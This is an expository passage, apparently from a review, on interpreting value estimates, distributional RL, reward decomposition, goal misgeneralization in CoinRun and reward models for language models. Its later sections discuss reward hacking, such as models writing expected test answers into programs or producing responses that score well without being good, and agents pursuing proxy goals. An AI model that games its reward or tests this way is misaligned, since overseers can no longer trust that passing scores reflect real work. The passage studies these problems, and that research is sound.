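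Splitting the forecast also lets researchers attribute each future reward separately to parts of the screen. Towers and colleagues applied Grad-CAM, a saliency method, to a Breakout screen. The ball mattered most for the reward one step ahead, while the bricks mattered more than the ball for the reward 40 steps ahead. This fits the game, since the remaining bricks limit what the agent can still earn. But on a screen from late in an episode, the ball was important for the distant reward and not for the immediate one, and the researchers had no explanation. Moving the ball or the bricks and recomputing the forecasts would test both patterns.

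Comparing the forecasts for two actions gives clearer results. In Seaquest, the forecast reward comes slightly sooner if the agent fires now than if it waits, and the two forecasts then converge. The agent loses almost nothing by waiting, presumably because it would fire a moment later anyway. The difference between the two Q-values alone couldn't show whether waiting delays the reward or makes it smaller.

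### Explaining a policy without retraining it

Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, train separate predictors for an agent's policy without changing the agent. Each predictor forecasts the total discounted reward over a fixed number of steps. Subtracting the nine-step forecast from the ten-step forecast gives the discounted reward expected at step ten. The predictors can also forecast events, and they can learn from experience collected by a different policy, so they can cover actions the agent would never choose.

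Ruggeri and colleagues tested this in a version of Taxi with limited fuel and a 10% chance that traffic blocks any move. With 10 units of fuel, the predictors gave a high probability of picking up the passenger at step 4 or 5 and dropping them off at step 9 or 10. With 9 units, they predicted refuelling between steps 4 and 12 and a pickup at step 18 or later. A lower Q-value could only hint that having one less unit of fuel changes the whole plan.

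The game is small enough to calculate the correct probabilities, so the researchers could check every forecast. The mean squared errors were below 0.001, but the largest error in a single probability was between 0.12 and 0.28, depending on the event, for actions the policy chose, and reached 0.78 for actions it didn't choose. So although the forecasts are accurate on average, an individual explanation can be badly wrong, especially if it is about an action the policy didn't choose.

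*TalkToAgent* (2025) also avoids retraining, but needs a simulator. A language model rewrites the reward function's code to return each component separately, and simulated continuations then show when each component arrives. This is the rollout method from earlier, with the rewards sorted by time and kind instead of added up.

Both approaches explain the original policy, but they replace the agent's forecast with a new one. If a DQN agent overestimates its return by half, accurate predictors or rollouts will show the rewards it will get, not the inflated rewards its network predicts. A researcher who wants to know what the agent's own estimate contains still has to examine that estimate.

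Robotics researchers sometimes predict the time left in a task directly. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes RynnValue, a model that outputs the number of seconds until a robot finishes. The survey treats time left and expected return as separate quantities because a change in speed makes a forecast of time left wrong, while a change in policy makes a forecast of return wrong.

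### Learning the spread of returns

The expected reward at each step does not determine how rewards at different steps depend on each other. Suppose the expected reward is 0.5 at each of two neighbouring steps. The agent may be certain to receive a reward of 1 at exactly one of them, so its total is always 1. Or it may have an independent 50% chance of receiving a reward of 1 at each step, so its total is 0 a quarter of the time and 2 a quarter of the time.

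Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to predict the probability of each possible return instead of the average. For a random return Z, the Bellman equation becomes

Z(s, a) ≗ r + γZ(s′, a′)

where ≗ means that both sides have the same probability distribution.

Their agent, C51, is a DQN whose network outputs 51 probabilities per action, one for each return from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.4. To build a training target, the algorithm takes the next state's distribution for the action with the highest average, multiplies every possible return by γ and adds the reward. The results rarely match the 51 allowed values, so the algorithm divides each probability between the two nearest. For example, with γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1, a return of 4 becomes 1 + 0.99 × 4 = 4.96. The algorithm assigns 60% of that return's probability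 to 4.8 and 40% to 5.2, which keeps the average at 4.96. Training then brings the network's probabilities closer to the target by minimising the cross-entropy, a standard loss for predicting categories.

The three situations with a value of 0.904 show what the methods can and can't tell apart.

| Situation | Value | Forecast by time step | Distribution of returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain reward of 1 in ten steps | 0.904 | 0.904 at step ten | Always 0.904 |
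| 90.4% chance of 1 now | 0.904 | 0.904 now | 1 in 90.4% of cases, otherwise 0 |
| 9.04% chance of 10 now | 0.904 | 0.904 now | 10 in 9.04% of cases, otherwise 0 |

A forecast of expected reward at each time step can't distinguish a likely small reward from an unlikely large one with the same expected value. The distribution of returns distinguishes all three situations, but it doesn't show when the reward will come. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would be the same for a certain reward of 0.904 now as for a certain reward of 1 in ten steps.

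Over five consecutive frames of Pong, C51's distribution had two peaks, one for a future in which a point was still to come and another for a future without it. The moment when the game awards a point depends on internal registers that the screen doesn't show. The agent's input also leaves out past rewards, so the network can't stop predicting the point as soon as it is awarded. An ordinary value estimate would lie between the peaks, at a return that neither future produces.

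Bellemare and colleagues show a Space Invaders screen on which firing immediately wastes the shot and eventually loses the game. The predicted return distributions for the three actions that include firing place substantial probability on a return of 0, while those for the safe actions don't. In DQN, which estimates only the mean return, the same danger would appear as a somewhat lower value.

The width of a distribution is harder to interpret than its peaks. Many of C51's distributions looked like bell curves, although the version of Atari it played involves no chance. Bellemare and colleagues attribute this to dividing probabilities between neighbouring values, which spreads out even a guaranteed return a little more with every update. The spread is also meant to describe how much returns vary when the agent plays, not how much the network still has to learn. On an unfamiliar screen, a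 network could output a narrow distribution in the wrong place.

C51 is a different agent from DQN, trained with a different loss, so it can't be used to interpret an existing DQN. It also plays much better, with a median score over 57 Atari games of 178% of the human level, compared with 79% for DQN. However, C51's distributions directly show the estimates that C51 itself acts on, because it picks the action whose distribution has the highest average.

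### One value for each kind of reward

In 2019, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues split the Q-value by the source of the reward in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*. A racing agent that swerves may be heading for the goal or avoiding a crash, and a single Q-value doesn't show which. If the environment reports each kind of reward separately, the agent can learn a separate Q_c for each kind c, and the total Q is their sum.

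All of these values have to describe the same future behaviour. The method therefore finds the next action a⁺ with the highest total over all kinds of reward, and uses it in every target:

Q_c(s, a) → r_c + γQ_c(s′, a⁺)

An earlier algorithm, HRA, instead computed the value of each kind of reward as if the agent's next action would be the best one for that reward alone. Suppose an agent can take either a treasure worth 15 or some gold worth 10, both one step away, and taking either ends the episode. The value of waiting a step then includes both the treasure and the gold, although the agent can take only one. With γ at 0.99, waiting seems to be worth 0.99 × (15 + 10) = 24.75, while taking the treasure is worth only 15. The agent therefore waits, and the same calculation applies at the next step.

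Something very similar happened in CliffWorld, a small grid game with cliffs, gold, a monster and treasure. An HRA agent stood directly below the treasure and kept walking into a wall. Its separate values showed why. It predicted gold for every action except the one that would have collected the treasure and ended the episode. The agent that used a common next action learned the best route, and its separate values almost exactly matched the correct ones, which the researchers had calculated from the rules. But the networks in this test were linear and had one input per square, so they were effectively lookup tables. The result is good evidence for the update rule, but little evidence of how accurate the separate values would be in a deep network whose only input is the screen.

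To explain a choice between two actions, Juozapaitis and colleagues subtract one action's value from the other's for each kind of reward. If there are many kinds, they look for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Suppose firing the main engine in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, gains 6 by avoiding a crash and 2 by reducing speed, but loses 3 in fuel and 1 in stability. The disadvantages add up to 4, so avoiding the crash alone is enough to explain the choice.

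Whether the decomposition explains the original agent depends on how the agent stores its values. In a table that starts at zero, adding up the separate updates gives exactly the ordinary Q-learning update, so the decomposed agent would make the same choices from the same experience. In a deep network, training on several separate errors changes the weights differently from training on their total, which produces a modified agent. In either case, the environment must supply the separate rewards during training. The designer also chooses the categories, as in reward models with several named scores, so a value for "gold" doesn't show which gold the agent will collect or when.

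The idea has spread beyond Q-learning. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* applies it to a broad class of actor-critic algorithms, in which the critic learns one value estimate per reward component. *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) separates the amount of each tactical feature expected to follow an action from that feature's weight in the reward. These forecasts are based on how the players in the data behaved, so they may not hold for a team that plays differently.

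*Strategy Masking* (2025) uses the separate values to change what an agent does. It multiplies each value by a weight before the agent compares its actions, and a designer can adjust the weights after training. Setting the weight for gold to zero, for instance, would make the agent choose as if gold were worth nothing, which directly tests whether a forecast of gold affects its choices. However, the remaining values are still based on the behaviour the agent learned before the change, so they may no longer accurately forecast the rewards it receives.

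## Whether expected reward shows what the agent pursues

If an agent collects coins, and its critic raises the estimate whenever a coin appears, it seems natural to conclude that the agent is pursuing coins. This inference has four premises:

1. The critic forecasts reward well on the levels the agent trained on.
2. Attribution finds the features on which the forecast depends.
3. The forecast would depend on the same features in other situations.
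4. The actor pursues whatever the critic rates highly.

If all four are true, reading the critic reveals the agent's goal. Here, "goal" means an outcome that the agent's behaviour keeps bringing about when circumstances change, without implying that the agent desires it. CoinRun is a good test of this inference because researchers can move the coin.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on the Procgen version of CoinRun, where the coin is next to the wall at the end of the level. They then moved the coin to a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Agents trained with different random seeds did the same.

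In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills in unfamiliar situations but earns little reward, because it appears to pursue something other than the reward it trained on. An agent that lost its skills would also earn little reward, but because it died or got stuck.

Other games gave similar results. An agent trained on mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. In a third game, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent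 the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory.

To distinguish a wrong goal from a loss of skill, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path τ. One assumes that the agent is pursuing some reward function R, and the other that it is following an arbitrary rule for reacting to what it observes. If the first explanation makes the path more probable, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each candidate goal:

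P(R | τ) ∝ P(τ | R) P(R)

A goal becomes more probable if an agent pursuing it would be likely to take the observed path. In a test on scripted paths in a small grid world, the calculated probability of being goal-directed was above 0.999 for an agent that walked to the goal's old position, and 0.067 for one that moved at random after a change of starting position. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger games.

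*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a simpler check. On levels where the true goal and the suspected substitute goal differ, it also scores each policy with a reward function for the substitute, which was not used in training. A policy that scores badly on the true goal but well on the substitute must have kept most of its skills.

In 2021, the group that moved the coin also tested the published agent from the original attribution study. Like their own agent, it collected the coin only when it happened to run into it. Researchers had found a coin feature that raised this agent's value estimate, yet the agent did not pursue the coin, so its goal could not be inferred from its critic.

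### Two forecasts that agree in training

The critic's forecasts were probably good on the training levels, although Langosco and colleagues don't report a comparison with rollouts. But if two goals always coincide, even a perfect forecast wouldn't show which one the agent pursues. Suppose one critic bases its estimate on the distance to the coin and another on the distance to the end wall. If the coin is worth 1 and γ is 0.999, their forecasts would be as follows.

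| Situation | Forecast from the coin | Forecast from the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Training level, coin and wall both 120 steps away | 0.887 | 0.887 |
| Altered level, coin 20 steps away, wall 120 steps away | 0.980 | 0.887 |
| Altered level, agent at the wall, coin 100 steps behind it | 0.905 | About 1 |

Training on ordinary levels wouldn't favour either critic, so the forecast a network learns depends on which is easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to learn a substitute goal when it involves simpler features than the real goal, or when the agent encounters it more often, as with the keys.

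### What happened to the coin's attribution

Attribution divides the estimate among features, but it has not clearly distinguished the two critics. When the 2021 group applied the original study's tools to levels with moved coins, the coin generally no longer had a positive attribution. Several features responded to coins, some of them together with buzzsaws or coloured ground, but none seemed to detect a coin regardless of its surroundings. The group described these results as somewhat inconclusive.

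One of the original study's researchers replied that he had no doubt the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but he saw several problems with the comparison. The original agent had trained on the version of CoinRun with velocity markings, while the altered levels came from the Procgen version, which has none. Either the alterations or the missing markings could therefore have changed the attributions.

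The group had also used the altered levels twice, first to select the features and then to compute their attributions. The method keeps only a few features, so it might leave out a coin feature that had a weaker effect on the estimate. Selecting the features on ordinary levels and then measuring them on altered ones would avoid this problem. The example patches can also mislead, because they show the places where a feature responds most strongly. Coins can appear in most of them even if the feature gives coins little weight.

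Even a real loss of attribution has two possible causes, because an attribution is an activation multiplied by its average gradient. Suppose that a coin next to the wall activates the coin feature at 1.0, and that each unit of activation adds 2% to the estimate, for an attribution of 2%. For a coin in the middle of a level, the attribution might be only 0.4%. The activation may have dropped to 0.2, which would mean the network barely detects the coin. Or each unit may now add only 0.4%, which would mean the network detects the coin but gives it less weight in the estimate. According to the reply, a mixture of the two is likely. Comparing activations and gradients separately on both kinds of level would show how much each contributes.

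These objections make it uncertain why the coin lost its attribution, but they don't justify inferring a goal from attributions. An attribution describes how the network calculates its estimate for a particular screen. Attributions can be correct on every ordinary level without showing what the network will do when the coin is not in its usual place.

In the 2022 paper, Langosco and colleagues used a simpler method, taking the gradient of the value estimate with respect to each pixel. As in the original study, the signs were hard to interpret, and they looked only at the size of the gradients. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin on both training and test levels. They concluded that the wall seemed more important than the coin, but that the coin might still matter somewhat.

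### The estimate at the end wall

The critic's output is more direct evidence of what the agent pursues. Langosco and colleagues collected 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a visible coin and some without, and averaged the value estimates. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. In 2021, the group had plotted the estimate over one episode in which the coin had been moved. The estimate may have reacted slightly to the coin, but it rose far more when the agent was about to reach the wall.

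If an agent runs past coins, a coin on a ledge above its path adds little to the agent's expected reward, so a critic that gives this coin no weight may still be correct.

When the agent reaches the end of the level, the true value is close to 1 if the coin is there, because the agent is about to collect it. If the coin is somewhere behind the agent, the true value is close to 0, because the agent doesn't usually go back for it. A critic that gives nearly the same high estimate in both cases is predicting a reward in the second case that the agent probably won't get. This is the best evidence that the critic has learned to rely on the end of the level instead of the coin, and it contradicts the premise that the coin feature found in training would matter elsewhere.

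### Moving the coin in a few training levels

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on sets of levels in which some of the coins were placed randomly. Randomising the coin's position in only 2% of the levels greatly reduced how often the agent missed the coin and ran to the end. One reader of the 2021 graph estimated that these failures fell to about a third. Randomising more levels reduced them further, although the same reader noticed that agents also died or got stuck more often.

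The researchers normally used 100,000 training levels, so 2% is about 2,000 levels. On these levels, the coin and the wall are in different places. When the agent reaches the wall without the coin, a forecast based on the wall is wrong by almost the full reward, and training can correct it. On the other 98%, forecasts based on the coin and on the wall still agree, so training on those levels doesn't push the network back towards relying on the wall.

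An agent that ignores coins will still hit some by accident, so the researchers calculated how often this would happen if the coin were invisible. Even the agent that had never trained with a moved coin hit it more often than this baseline. It may therefore have had a tendency to go for coins that was too weak to show in most episodes.

This experiment measured what the agents did and didn't test whether their critics also began to depend on the coin, though the way training corrects the forecast suggests they would. Also, 2% doesn't seem to be enough in general. When the researchers placed the cheese at random within a region in the top right corner of the maze, the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

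*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies, on a much larger scale, how training affects goals. It covers agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each tested in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and tries to predict their behaviour from how they were trained. This avoids having to infer goals from the critic, but it means training many agents.

### The actor goes through the wall

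The fourth premise holds by design for DQN, because DQN uses its value estimates to choose actions. The main uncertainty is how those estimates change in unfamiliar situations. A trained PPO agent acts without its critic, so the premise needs testing for PPO.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that PPO's actor needs features useful for choosing actions, while its critic needs features useful for predicting returns. If every action in a state leads to the same high return, the critic's estimate is high, but it doesn't lead the actor to favor any action.

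Langosco and colleagues tested whether the actor and critic had learned the same goal by letting the agent pass through the end wall. In a typical episode, the critic's value estimate peaked around step 35, when the agent was just left of the wall. If the actor had sought the states with the highest estimates, the agent would have stayed there or come back. Instead, it kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it reached it. They conclude that the critic had learned the goal "move to the wall", while the actor had learned "move right".

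The test clearly shows that the actor doesn't seek out the states with the highest estimates. It is weaker evidence that the actor and critic learned different goals, because a correct forecast peaks just before a reward arrives and then falls, as the Seaquest estimate did when the torpedo hit. During training, the coin was next to the wall and collecting it ended the episode. A high estimate just left of the wall therefore meant that the reward was a step or two away, not that staying there would bring reward.

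An agent heading for the wall would also keep moving right until it got there, and neither the actor nor the critic had any training on what comes after. Putting the wall to the agent's left, with open ground to the right, would separate the two goals better, because only an actor that had learned "move to the wall" rather than "move right" should turn round.

Once training has ended, the fall in the estimate behind the wall can't change what the agent does, just as a negative estimate can't send the Crafter agent into lava. If training had continued, going through the wall without getting a reward would have produced a negative TD error, and the agent would gradually have become less likely to do it. The actor and critic can therefore keep disagreeing in situations that never occur during training.

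### Looking for a forecast inside the actor

The actor could still contain its own forecast, which might be a better guide to its goals than the critic's, but in principle it doesn't need one. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line, accepting good ones and rejecting defective ones. To act perfectly, the actor only has to distinguish situations in which it should accept from those in which it should reject. The return also depends on how many parts are still to come, which the actor can ignore.

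Actual networks retain more than this minimum. In Procgen, the same researchers measured the mutual information between a network's activations and the return that followed, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It was 37% higher in the actor and 41% higher in the critic when the two used separate networks instead of sharing one. So the actor's activations contain information about future reward. But the position of a saw helps with both choosing a jump and predicting the return, so the actor may contain this information only because it needs the same features to choose actions.

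In *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues looked for a value estimate directly in PPO agents trained to play Pong against each other. They mostly studied one agent whose actor and critic were separate networks. They suspected the actor would need an internal representation of value to choose actions.

They first trained probes without giving them any correct values. They adapted Contrast-Consistent Search, a method that finds information in a network's activations by using pairs of inputs whose answers should be opposite. In Pong, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a state s and the same state seen from the other side, s′, should have opposite values. The probe outputs a number f between −1 and 1, and training minimises

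L = (f(s) + f(s′))² + α [ (1 − |f(s)|)² + (1 − |f(s′)|)² ]

The first part is zero when the two outputs are opposite. A probe that always outputs 0 would also make it zero, so the second part, weighted by α, penalises outputs close to 0.

This method found directions resembling value in the late layers of the critic. In the actor and the critic's early layers, it tended to find which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching. Changing α made little difference.

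The loss function can explain this. When the ball is on one player's side, it is not on the other's, so a probe that outputs 1 for one player and −1 for the other has a loss of 0. If a rally is slightly in one player's favour, the true values might be 0.3 and −0.3. These are also opposites, but the second part of the loss is α × (0.7² + 0.7²) = 0.98α. For any positive α, a probe that tracks the ball's side therefore has a lower loss than one that outputs the correct values. The method would work best near the end of a rally, when the outcome is almost certain.

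Dumas and colleagues also trained supervised probes, using the critic's output for each screen as the correct answer. These probes did find the value estimate in the actor's network. However, they didn't measure how closely either kind of probe matched the critic's estimates or the actual returns. The critic's predictions were also poor, mostly staying near even until the ball had passed the agent. A probe could therefore reproduce much of the critic's output by detecting that the ball had gone past.

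A reader suggested testing the probes on artificial screens, such as ones where the paddle misses the ball by increasing distances. A probe's output should change with this distance if it reads expected reward, but not if it reads which side the ball is on. Another objection was that an actor that uses a value to choose its actions should compute it in the middle of the network. The researchers replied that they had probed the middle layers, but that the ball features dominated there.

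The method also needs two players with opposite interests. For other games, the researchers sketched a different approach, in which a probe learns to give the trained policy a higher value than noisier versions of it. Other terms in the probe's loss would compare its output with the rewards that followed. A reader called the use of true rewards "cheating", because the probe might then learn what actually happens instead of what the agent expects. This is a serious problem for any search for the actor's own forecast, because if the agent expects a reward at the end wall and none arrives, a probe trained on actual returns would learn to correct the mistake researchers are trying to find.

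A probe that predicts the value estimate well may be detecting something else. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) describes probes trained to predict the critic's output in a game about pushing boxes onto targets. The researchers think these probes probably count, indirectly, the squares the agent will step on, because that number almost completely determines the value. The network could represent a plan that determines the value without representing the value separately.

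Probes also go out of date as the agent learns. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), another study of a Sokoban agent, uses new data and new probes for each stage of training because the probes' targets depend on the agent's current behaviour. Values also depend on that behaviour, so probes for them need the same updating.

Finding a value in the actor would be more informative if changing it also changed the agent's actions. In Pong, researchers could shift the actor's activations along the direction found by the probe and record how the paddle moves. As a control, they could shift the activations by the same amount in other directions, including those for the ball's position. Without such a test, the supervised result shows that the actor contains information about value, but not that the actor uses it.

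### Whether agents aim at reward

An agent that predicts reward accurately could still be pursuing something else. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that researchers too readily assume that reinforcement learning produces agents whose goal is reward. His argument concerns algorithms like PPO, where reward determines how training changes the network. Training strengthens the computations that led to rewarded behaviour, and those computations need not involve reward.

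In Turner's example, an agent puts rubbish in a bin while a person presses a button to reward it. The computations behind its actions recognise rubbish and move it to the bin, so training strengthens them. If the agent later learns that the button controls its training, this knowledge alone gives it no reason to press the button. Turner says an agent optimises reward only if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without the reward.

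Turner argues that agents selected for high reward need not pursue reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If the goal is the only red object in training, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected humans for genetic fitness without making fitness their main aim. The CoinRun result fits this argument, because training selected for reaching the end wall just as strongly as for reaching the coin.

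A critic learns to predict the return whatever the actor is pursuing. Finding that it forecasts reward therefore confirms that its training worked, but is not evidence that the actor aims at reward.

The strongest reply, from the 2024 discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, concerns what a network can learn to do after its weights stop changing. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers, only one of which gives reward. If that is the left lever during training, a network without memory learns to pull it, and continues to do so even if the reward switches to the right lever after training ends.

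If the network has a memory and sees the rewards it has received, and the lever that gives reward changes from time to time during training, the network learns to use its reward history to work out which lever to pull. After a switch, the trained network pulls the wrong lever a few times, perhaps five, and then changes to the other without any further adjustment of its weights. The training algorithm may be the same simple one in both cases, but in the second it has produced an agent that optimises reward. The reply also uses the evolution example to support the opposite conclusion, since evolution can't plan but produced humans who make plans to win at Go.

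The reply is a convincing objection to any claim that such algorithms never produce agents that pursue reward, but it doesn't show that they usually do. The lever agent needs a memory, rewards among its inputs, and training in which the source of reward changes. The CoinRun agents had none of these. Pulling the lever that gives reward is also the lever agent's task, so the example can't show whether the agent would prefer a reward without the task, as Turner's definition requires. To find out, researchers would have to offer the trained agent a choice between the reward and the task.

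Much of the disagreement is about how common reward-seeking will be. In a review of Turner's essay, Järviniemi wrote that its basic point, that agents don't pursue reward by definition, is compatible with many of them pursuing it. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025), Turner distinguishes an agent that raises its reward for its own sake from one that finds an unintended way to do the task, such as writing the expected test answers into a program. He maintains that almost all observed cases are of the second kind, though a reader doubted that the distinction is a natural one. Still, he considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models already have a concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen computations that use it.

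## What carries over to reward models for language models

A video game's rules determine the reward, but no such rule can determine whether a chatbot's answer is helpful. Developers therefore often train a second network, the reward model, to score answers, and use its scores as the reward. Like a critic, a reward model turns a situation into a single number, and researchers have started to study it with many of the same tools. But only some of the findings about value estimates apply to reward models, because a critic's number estimates future reward, while a reward model's number is used as the reward itself.

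### Learning a score from pairs of responses

A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer outputs one number instead of probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, describe how developers train it. People read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the network learns to give the chosen response a higher score. Training usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that a judge prefers response y₁ to response y₂ depends only on the difference between their scores:

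P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x is the prompt and r is the score. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the judge's actual choice:

L = −log σ( r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected) )

Suppose two responses have scores of 2.0 and 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the first response has a preference probability of 0.82. The loss is 0.20 if the judge picked the first response and 1.70 if the judge picked the second. Adding 10 to both scores gives 12.0 and 10.5, with the same difference, the same probability and the same loss. (Doubling both scores does matter, because it raises the probability to 0.95.)

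The loss therefore leaves the zero point of the scores arbitrary, and the zero point can differ between prompts because judges compare only responses to the same prompt. A score of 2.0 isn't an amount of expected reward, and a response to another prompt that scores 3.0 isn't necessarily better. In contrast, a CoinRun critic's estimate would be wrong by 10 if it rose from 0.86 to 10.86.

Scores differ widely between real reward models. Christian and colleagues used ten of them to score every token in their vocabularies as a response to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models' average scores ranged from about −30 to about +17. Yet all ten ranked among the top 31 on RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether reward models give the better of two responses a higher score.

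Developers mainly use the scores to train the language model or to choose among its responses. To train it, they can use PPO, with the language model as the policy and the score of each finished response as the reward. To choose among responses, they can generate several and keep the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-n selection. Best-of-n has the same selection problem as DQN's maximum, because the response with the highest score is often one that the reward model has scored too highly. Researchers call it reward hacking when training pushes a language model towards responses that score well but aren't good.

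A reward model corresponds to the rule in CoinRun that collecting the coin earns a point, not to the critic, which predicts the points still to come.

| | Value estimate | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| What it predicts | The average return from a state | Which response a judge would prefer, through the difference between two scores |
| For which policy | One particular policy, usually the agent's current one | None, since it scores a text regardless of what produced it |
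| Over what horizon | All later rewards, discounted | None, since it scores a finished response |
| Training signal | Rewards received and the network's own later estimates | Judges' choices between pairs of responses |
| What can check it | Rollouts from the same state | More judgements |

The last difference, which affects every test of a reward model, is that researchers can settle doubts about a critic's estimate with rollouts but can check a preference score only by collecting more judgements. The new judges may have different standards. Christian and colleagues compared their reward models with 1.8 million choices from a website where visitors rank people, things and ideas from Wikipedia. But these visitors were answering "Which do you rank higher?", not judging a chatbot's replies, so when their choices differ from a reward model's scores, it isn't clear that the model is wrong.

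In mathematics, researchers can check whether a reward model gives the correct answer the higher score. This tests the model against a standard the researchers chose. If the judges who supplied the training data preferred well-written wrong answers, a model that scores those answers higher will fail the test even though it predicts the judges accurately.

### Reward functions learned in simple games

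The study of learned reward functions also began with games, where researchers know the true reward. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained networks to predict that reward from an expert's play in small grid worlds and Atari games. The networks learned from the true reward at each step rather than from preferences, so bad labels can't explain their mistakes.

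In one grid world, the goal was in either the top left or the bottom right corner, and the agent earned a reward of 1 for covering it. A network trained to predict this reward received pictures from before and after each step. Applying the true rule requires finding the goal in the first picture and checking whether the agent covers it in the second. But when Michaud and colleagues calculated the gradient of the predicted reward with respect to each pixel, nearly all the sensitivity was in the second picture. They guessed that the network had instead learned to output 0 if a goal was visible after the step and 1 otherwise. This rule gives the right result on ordinary screens because the agent hides the goal by standing on it.

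They tested this guess with edited pictures. With no goal in the picture, the network output a value close to 1 instead of 0. With two goals and the agent on one of them, it output nearly 0 instead of 1, and with many goals the output was negative. The visible goal and the reward had always gone together in training, like the coin and the wall in CoinRun. This is direct evidence that a learned reward function can depend on a correlate of the reward instead of its cause, and that counterfactual inputs can reveal the error.

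The mistake didn't always affect behaviour. Michaud and colleagues put a goal in both corners and trained some PPO agents on the true reward and others on the learned one. The two groups earned almost the same true return. The learned function output about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less than 0 for everything else, so reaching a goal was still the best thing to do. They point out that the learned function would fail badly in a world with an object that removes all the goals, because it would reward the agent for going to that object.

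In Atari, the researchers used the blurring method that Greydanus and colleagues had applied to actors and critics. The most salient region for the learned reward function was the ball in Breakout and the score display in Seaquest. Seaquest updates the displayed score at the same time as the reward, so the network only had to detect a change in the digits. Breakout updates the display one step later. When the researchers removed the score display, the Breakout predictions stayed the same and the Seaquest predictions became much noisier.

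The noisy Seaquest function could still train an agent. With the score visible, an agent trained on the learned reward earned a true return of 712, or 41% of the 1,746 earned by an agent trained on the true reward. Without the score, the learned function lost its most important feature, but an agent trained on it still earned 540, or 58% of the 934 earned with the true reward.

Saliency can't predict such results because it treats all changes in the output alike. Doubling every reward is a large change that leaves the best policy as it was, while swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may be a small change that alters it. More generally, for any function Φ of the state, replacing the reward R with

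R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

leaves the optimal policy unchanged. If Φ is the value function, this expression is the TD error. A learned reward function could thus contain a forecast of later rewards and still train the same behaviour, which is one more reason not to read its output at a single step as the reward someone intended.

Not every tool carried over from value estimates to reward models, even within games. Michaud and colleagues found that integrated gradients and Shapley values performed poorly in this setting. Integrated gradients had produced readable results in CoinRun, but there they were applied to a hidden layer of a network trained on many different levels.

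### Splitting a score along the reward head

The structure of a language model makes one kind of attribution easier. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a second part called an MLP, which processes each token separately. Both add their outputs to a running list of numbers. At the last token, the reward head multiplies the final list h by a fixed list of weights w and adds a constant b. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for studying reward models, uses this to write the score as a sum:

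r = w·h + b = w·h₀ + Σ ( w·attentionₗ + w·MLPₗ ) + b

Here h₀ is the input to the first layer, and the sum runs over all layers. Each term is one component's contribution. As with integrated gradients, the contributions add up to the whole, but here the calculation needs no path from a baseline, because the last step is linear. (The network also rescales the list just before the reward head, and Nadaf treats this as part of w.)

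Nadaf applied the library to two 32-layer reward models. One, from Skywork, outputs a single score, and the other, ArmoRM, combines 19 scores with weights that depend on the prompt. In both models, the final layer's MLP was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of 200 RewardBench preference pairs in every category examined.

To test whether these components were also causally important, Nadaf used activation patching. He ran the network on the preferred response, replaced one component's activations with those from the rejected response, and recorded how much the score changed. The table gives the rank correlation between the size of a component's contribution and the size of its patching effect, across 64 components. A correlation of 1 would mean that attribution and patching rank the components identically.

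| Preference pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Average | −0.256 | −0.027 |

Attribution didn't predict the patching effects in either model. For the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs had the largest attributed contributions (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91), but patching the late MLPs had almost no effect. Patching the MLPs in the first two layers had the largest effects (30.31 and 11.53).

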